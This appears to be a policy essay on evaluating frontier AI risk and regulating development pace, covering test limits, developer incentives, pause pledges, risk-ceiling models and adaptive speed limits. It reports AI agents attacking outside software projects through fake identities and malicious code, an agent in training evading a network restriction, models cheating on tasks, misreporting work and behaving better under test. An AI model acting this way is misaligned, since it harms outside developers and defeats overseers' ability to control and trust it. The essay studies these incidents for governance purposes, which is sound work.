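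Test runs without misbehavior change beliefs less than people might expect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is of a dangerous kind that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, and a 90 percent chance that it never misbehaves. After 300 clean runs, her estimate of the danger falls only to 7.6 percent, and after 3,000 it falls to about 0.5 percent. But if the dangerous kind misbehaves only in circumstances the testers never create, her estimate stays at 10 percent however many runs they do.

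A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and slipping malicious code into their work. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change in wording cut the failure rate thirtyfold, so neither figure is the model's general failure rate.

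AISI's result also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out these attacks. OpenAI's test with a planted target had suggested the opposite, although both tests involved an agent stuck on a hard hacking task with a forbidden shortcut in reach. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to its card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

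Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use. This is one reason Apollo Research, which tests for deception, said the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Scoring is another problem. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. A government restricting models with a horizon above, say, 40 hours could have used the same data to justify either restricting Sol or leaving it unrestricted.

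Findings of low ability also depend on how hard the testers tried. Thezvi objects to giving much weight to failures such as a model sitting idle for eight hours of a $10,000 study, since no smart user would let that happen. Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold for novel weapons rests partly on weaknesses it also saw in Mythos 5.1. If skilled users could work around those weaknesses, the finding would understate what Opus 5.5 can do.

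### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer that finds its model poses little risk can sell it sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies in the standoff were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research has brought "great cost and delays".

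Yet OpenAI reported two unwelcome findings in a month. The Critical rating is weaker evidence of honesty than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the rating also shows customers that the model is extremely good at something they want to buy. Few customers want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI announced the shelving the day before its annual developer conference. The decision may still have helped repair OpenAI's reputation for caution, which its agents' break-ins had damaged.

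The incentive probably leads to false results less than it shapes choices that look technical, such as which tests to run, how long to run them and where to set the thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons before its August report, and it announced the changes in that report. It may have had good reasons, but a company that sets its own thresholds and tests its own models against them can change either the thresholds or the tests.

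The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, an early example of an AI advisor commenting on how dangerous AI is. Anthropic trained Claude and benefits if it agrees with the assessment, which is the weakness Goldhaber worried about.

Many people propose outside evaluators as the remedy. In September Dario Amodei called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since that call, and lists METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested it before release.

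The outsiders who tested Astra were useful, since they supplied the most damaging result in OpenAI's card, but they had little time. Apollo had three days, and AISI could not finish its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks. They also had no power over the release, which went ahead with their warnings published alongside it. Evaluators who rely on a company for access may hesitate to annoy it, and those who joined the field because they fear AI may see danger more readily than safety. Longer access, a guaranteed right to publish and payment from someone other than the developer would help with the first problem. The second requires evaluators who disagree with one another, as the pessimist and the optimist did about the test.

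### Whether a high finding would stop anyone

The Critical rating delayed Astra by weeks. OpenAI first said on 7 August that the model might have reached the threshold, and released it 27 days later. The company had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused again in September. Mint reports that on 20 September an agent in training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions. Findings of high risk do lead to restraint, but so far the restraint has been voluntary, and the company that imposed it can end it.

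Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

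Critics objected to the loss of a fixed stopping point. Transformer titled its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear tripwires, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's reason follows the same logic as the game between two rival countries, in which a player's worst outcome is to hold back while the other rushes. The argument is serious, but any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use it, and most companies probably think that of themselves. A promise to stop if the others stop would meet Anthropic's objection and still bind the company when it mattered. OpenAI's pause of some of its work in August also suggests that a company can pause alone for a short time. Days earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough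 for it not to slow down.

Under Anthropic's old pledge, a finding that safeguards were inadequate would have been enough, at least on paper, to require it to stop. The new policy also makes that duty depend on how far ahead Anthropic is, so even an excellent advisor's report of high risk and a close race would not oblige Anthropic to stop.

In September OpenAI proposed a rule that would instead require developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power already ask for safety cases. If the rule applied to every company, it would also address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone.

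The proposal would also make waiting the default, so reassuring results would speed up training, as they sped up recombinant DNA research after 1976. The rule of three suggests that a developer could never run enough clean tests to rule out a rare disaster, so an honest judge would have to require an explanation of why the disaster is unlikely, as the experts at Falmouth had for K-12. Anthropic's August report is an attempt at such an explanation, and its conclusion is that the risk is "low". A judge might accept that in a safety case, but a monthly cap on risk, which others have proposed, would require a probability.

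## Rules that tie the pace of development to measured risk

A government could decide in advance how fast companies may develop AI at each level of measured risk, so that it wouldn't have to settle the argument again with every new finding. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", which means giving people the option to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic futures humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith argues that if they still oppose slowing down, their plan for those futures is to die.

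People need to believe less to accept this case than to accept a call to slow down now. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that people will need the brakes can support building them while expecting never to use them. Carlsmith grants that what people learn may weigh against restraint, and he wants any system of brakes to include a way to approve further development. At each new level of capability, developers could go ahead once they showed that the next step was safe enough. He thinks countries are less likely to adopt a system that only prohibits.

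### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published tentative proposals for US regulation. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes one of the AI Futures Project's options, a risk ceiling. Each company could impose an existential risk of no more than, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

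The ceiling caps the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is $\lambda$ for $t$ months, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If one company stayed at the example ceiling of 0.01 a month for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. If three companies did so, the total hazard would be 0.36 and the chance about 30 percent. The ceiling is quite loose, and the total risk it allows grows as more companies reach the frontier.

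A company whose measured hazard is below the ceiling of 0.01 a month faces no delay. If assessors put a company's hazard at 0.001, it could go as fast as it liked, and could even drop precautions until its hazard had risen tenfold. If they put it at 0.05, the company would have to slow down or become safer. Better analysis could therefore speed a company up or slow it down, and everyone would know beforehand which findings would have which effect.

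A government that sets a ceiling on the risk a company may impose each month doesn't know how long the ceiling will delay development. If it orders a one-year pause instead, it knows the length of the delay but not how much risk will remain.

### How much delay a ceiling could cause

Gan, an economist, asks how long a company would need to get under a ceiling, and whether a government could promise to keep the delay under a year so that a rival country would not overtake its own. His model begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. "Catastrophe" here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

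The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the danger per month of running a model as capable as the current one, $k$ is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, per unit of capability gained, and $v$ is the number of units the developer gains per month. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to $S$ halves them.

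Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and warns that they are judgements, not estimates. Under these inputs, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Requiring approved safety cases would cut that chance to about 40 percent. If the leading country stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Gan uses the fall to 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is. He assumes that the safety-case system amounts to a 12-month pause at the start. By the formula for $P$, a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The pause adds 0.018, because the existing model stays in use. A year of ordinary safety research must therefore reduce the hazard after the pause from 1.386 to 0.493, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

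He sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The rest is short:

1. The final model, with no safety knowledge, would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. (That is about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.)
2. This is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months.
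4. Getting under the ceiling would therefore take at least 17.2 months.

The 17.2 months is the minimum length of the whole period, not a delay added to the 18 months. A real developer would need longer, because it also has to spend computing power on making its AI more capable. With a year's delay, it has 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough, and no rule could satisfy both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

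Gan then finds a strategy that does work, in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original 18-month path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. The strategy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent that productive, and at that minimum the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

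How a company obeys the ceiling matters as much as the ceiling itself. In the model, danger rises steeply, and three-quarters of it comes in the last three months. At full speed, the hazard stays below the ceiling for the first 13 months, so a rule based only on present hazard would let the company carry on as usual. If it does, and then slows just enough to stay at the ceiling while moving the freed computing power into safety research, it also finishes a year late, but the chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. It spends more than a year at the maximum hazard the rule allows, while a company that began with safety research has already dealt with most of the danger.

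The ceiling can make catastrophe more likely if safety research is weak. Gan also models research that is a quarter as productive, with the risk at full speed still 75 percent. In that case, a company that slowed only when it reached the ceiling would need 52 extra months, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 95 percent because people would live alongside dangerous systems for years. A ceiling on total risk over the whole period would limit that chance directly.

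### The same ceiling with a smaller danger

Others put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting team Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He reruns the model with these lower risks and finds the same requirements for safety research. But he lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so that obeying it always takes the whole year. He does not study what happens when the estimate of danger falls and the ceiling stays the same, as it would under a law that set a fixed number.

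Suppose the developer does only safety research for as long as it needs to, then follows the full-speed path with its usual 5 percent of computing power on safety. In his equations, the hazard is highest at the very end, and this peak shrinks in proportion to the total hazard.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Highest monthly hazard at full speed | Delay needed to stay under 0.0492 a month |
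|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 1.20 | 13.5 months |
| 25 percent | 0.25 | 6.9 months |
| 10 percent | 0.09 | 2.6 months |
| 5 percent | 0.044 | None |

If the assessed risk is below about 5.5 percent, the ceiling never slows anyone. With a ceiling of exactly 1 percent for each of three companies, that threshold would be about 3.4 percent. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Even if all of that risk fell within these 18 months, neither ceiling would cause any delay. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, so the experts might have given a higher figure for loss of control. Still, anyone who supports the 1 percent ceiling because it will slow AI development is assuming that the assessors will be considerably more worried than those experts were.

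### Speed limits that move with the evidence

In these calculations the government knows the hazard, but in practice the company usually knows more than the government and has different interests. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what rule a regulator should choose in that position.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm can learn more by running the technology on a larger scale, but it can't undo an expansion, so if the technology is harmful, learning this way also causes harm. The firm can also learn by waiting, because some side effects only show up with time, but waiting postpones the benefits. The decision-maker in Bostrom's testing policy also learns while she waits, but she decides for herself, whereas the regulator in this model has to steer a firm that does not bear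 all the harm, or that captures more than its share of the gains.

The rule they recommend is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only what she knows at the time. She raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring and can stop any further expansion when it is alarming, though she can't reverse what has already happened. Below the cap, the firm does as it likes and pays no tax.

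Suppose that expanding is worth 100 to society if the technology is beneficial and −100 if it is harmful. The firm also gains 100 if the technology is beneficial, but loses only 20 if it is harmful. Society is better off expanding if the technology is more than 50 percent likely to be beneficial, while the firm wants to expand if that chance is above about 17 percent.

If the regulator thinks the chance is 30 percent, the limit stops the firm from expanding, though it would like to. If she thinks it is 70 percent, she allows expansion. If the firm then privately learns that the chance is 10 percent, it chooses not to expand, which saves society an expected loss of 80. If it learns that the chance is 40 percent, it expands anyway and society loses 20 on average. The regulator can't prevent this, but she would have made the same mistake if she had made the decision herself, because she did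 not know what the firm knew.

The firm is always more willing to take risks than society is, so whenever it chooses to go slower than the limit, society also prefers the slower pace. The regulator therefore does at least as well, on average, as if she had run the technology herself. No rule can guarantee her more, because the firm may know nothing that she doesn't.

This is the idea behind the first of Koh and Sanguanmoo's two theorems, which is that an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however much its interests differ from society's in the ways the model allows.

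The other theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her rule. Other rules can give the same guarantee at the outset, but at some point the regulator would do better to replace them, and a firm that foresees this can change its behaviour to influence the new rule. According to the theorem, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that she would never want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. This is because it already reflects what she would choose at each date.

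The results support tying limits to evidence, but they don't support any particular limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them. Their model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the pressures that make companies and countries race.

As an example of how the evidence can change, Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the 2023 open letter in which a number of public figures called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They wrote in June 2026 that the call was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator following Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule might have been ready to raise the limit in June and to hold it down in July.

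### Measuring the hazard

Nobody can yet measure the hazard nearly as accurately as these rules assume. Clean test results cannot establish that a rare disaster is unlikely, for the same reasons that the 2026 tests on frontier models were hard to interpret. Gan acknowledges that his model idealises the measurement, and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, the number his results depend on most.

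Assessors would therefore have to use judgement, and a rule would need a way to combine judgements that differ. Suppose three assessors put a company's hazard at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent a month, and the ceiling is 1 percent. The company could proceed if the rule used the median, which is 0.5 percent, but not if it used the average, which is about 1.9 percent. A lawmaker might choose between the two without realising that the choice could decide whether a company may proceed.

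A government could instead regulate how companies use their computing power, which is easier to check than a probability. The AI Futures Project also suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of it on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which would leave little for making AI more capable. Inspectors would still find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and the rules cause the same delay whether the danger is large or small. In Gan's model, similar requirements add about 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

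Measuring risk is even harder between countries. Carlsmith thinks a domestic regulator could examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors, as regulators in other industries do. An international body that approved American AI projects would probably employ Chinese staff, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them would reach the Chinese government. A country would then have to choose between giving up its lead by sharing its secrets and asking others to trust its own estimate of the risk.

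### Who has to prove what

Any rule that depends on evidence needs a provision for when the evidence is missing or late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework on this point. The framework would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each frontier model before its release. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

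If developers had to wait for CAISI to finish, a staff shortage would delay every model, including the safe ones. When the evidence is incomplete, the default rule determines whether development may continue. Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent a month and assessors can say only that a model's hazard is between 0.1 and 5 percent a month. The company must stop if it has to prove that the hazard is below the ceiling, but may continue if the government has to prove that it is above.

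A good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. Companies know what their models did in training, and they decide which outsiders may test them and for how long. If a government can act only on proof of danger, it must rely on the companies it would restrict to provide that proof, and a company that runs fewer tests is less likely to produce any. Requiring proof then delays regulation even when the danger is real, and delays it most for the dangers that are hardest to test for, such as loss of control. Carlsmith thinks a company whose work might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear standards.

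The argument on the other side is that acting on dangers that may not exist can itself do harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that the precautionary approach, which means acting to prevent harm even without scientific certainty, takes the risk of irreversible harm seriously. But they warn that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight and delay its benefits. Driving development elsewhere would partly defeat the purpose of the rules, because the work would continue under worse supervision.

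Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid overregulating in the short term and meanwhile build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on Noahpinion by researchers at the Institute for Progress, takes a similar position. The researchers think some preparation is worthwhile even though it is unclear how far automated AI research will speed up progress or create severe risks. One of their reasons is that a political backlash against disruption could produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

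These proposals are practical versions of Carlsmith's brakes, and people who disagree about the risk can support them for the same reason. Their weakness is that the capacity takes time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed crosses the ceiling less than five months before the end, so a government that began writing definitions then would be far too late. To be ready in time, a government would have to act on a forecast well before the measured hazard looked alarming, and forecasts are the kind of evidence that is easiest to dispute.

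### Limits that outlast their reasons

Conversely, a government might keep a limit after the evidence stops supporting it, as happened for a while with the rules on recombinant DNA. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. He thinks the decision should depend on what another year of delay would achieve, because waiting has its own dangers.

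He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year. On those figures, delay is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight we give future generations. He thinks this is easy for a few years but maybe not for decades. Suppose the risk has fallen to 0.5 percent and another year of research would cut it by a tenth, or 0.05 points. That is less than even the lower threshold, so by this reckoning development should proceed. Advocates who insist on proof of safety would still wait, because a 1-in-200 chance of disaster remains.

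A ceiling on measured hazard should avoid this problem, since it stops slowing companies once their measured hazard falls below it. But this works only if the assessors are willing to report the fall. An official who would be blamed for a catastrophe but not for delayed cures has a reason to keep the estimate high. A company with a product to sell has the opposite incentive. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems don't cover such an official, because they assume a regulator who wants whatever is best for society.

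Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date, as one way to stop the institutions behind a slowdown from entrenching themselves. If the limit expires before the evidence is ready, a sunset clause has the same effect as CAISI's missed deadline, and development resumes because nobody finished the assessment. A government could instead let a limit lapse unless assessors publish a new estimate above the ceiling, and give the assessors the access and money to produce one in time.
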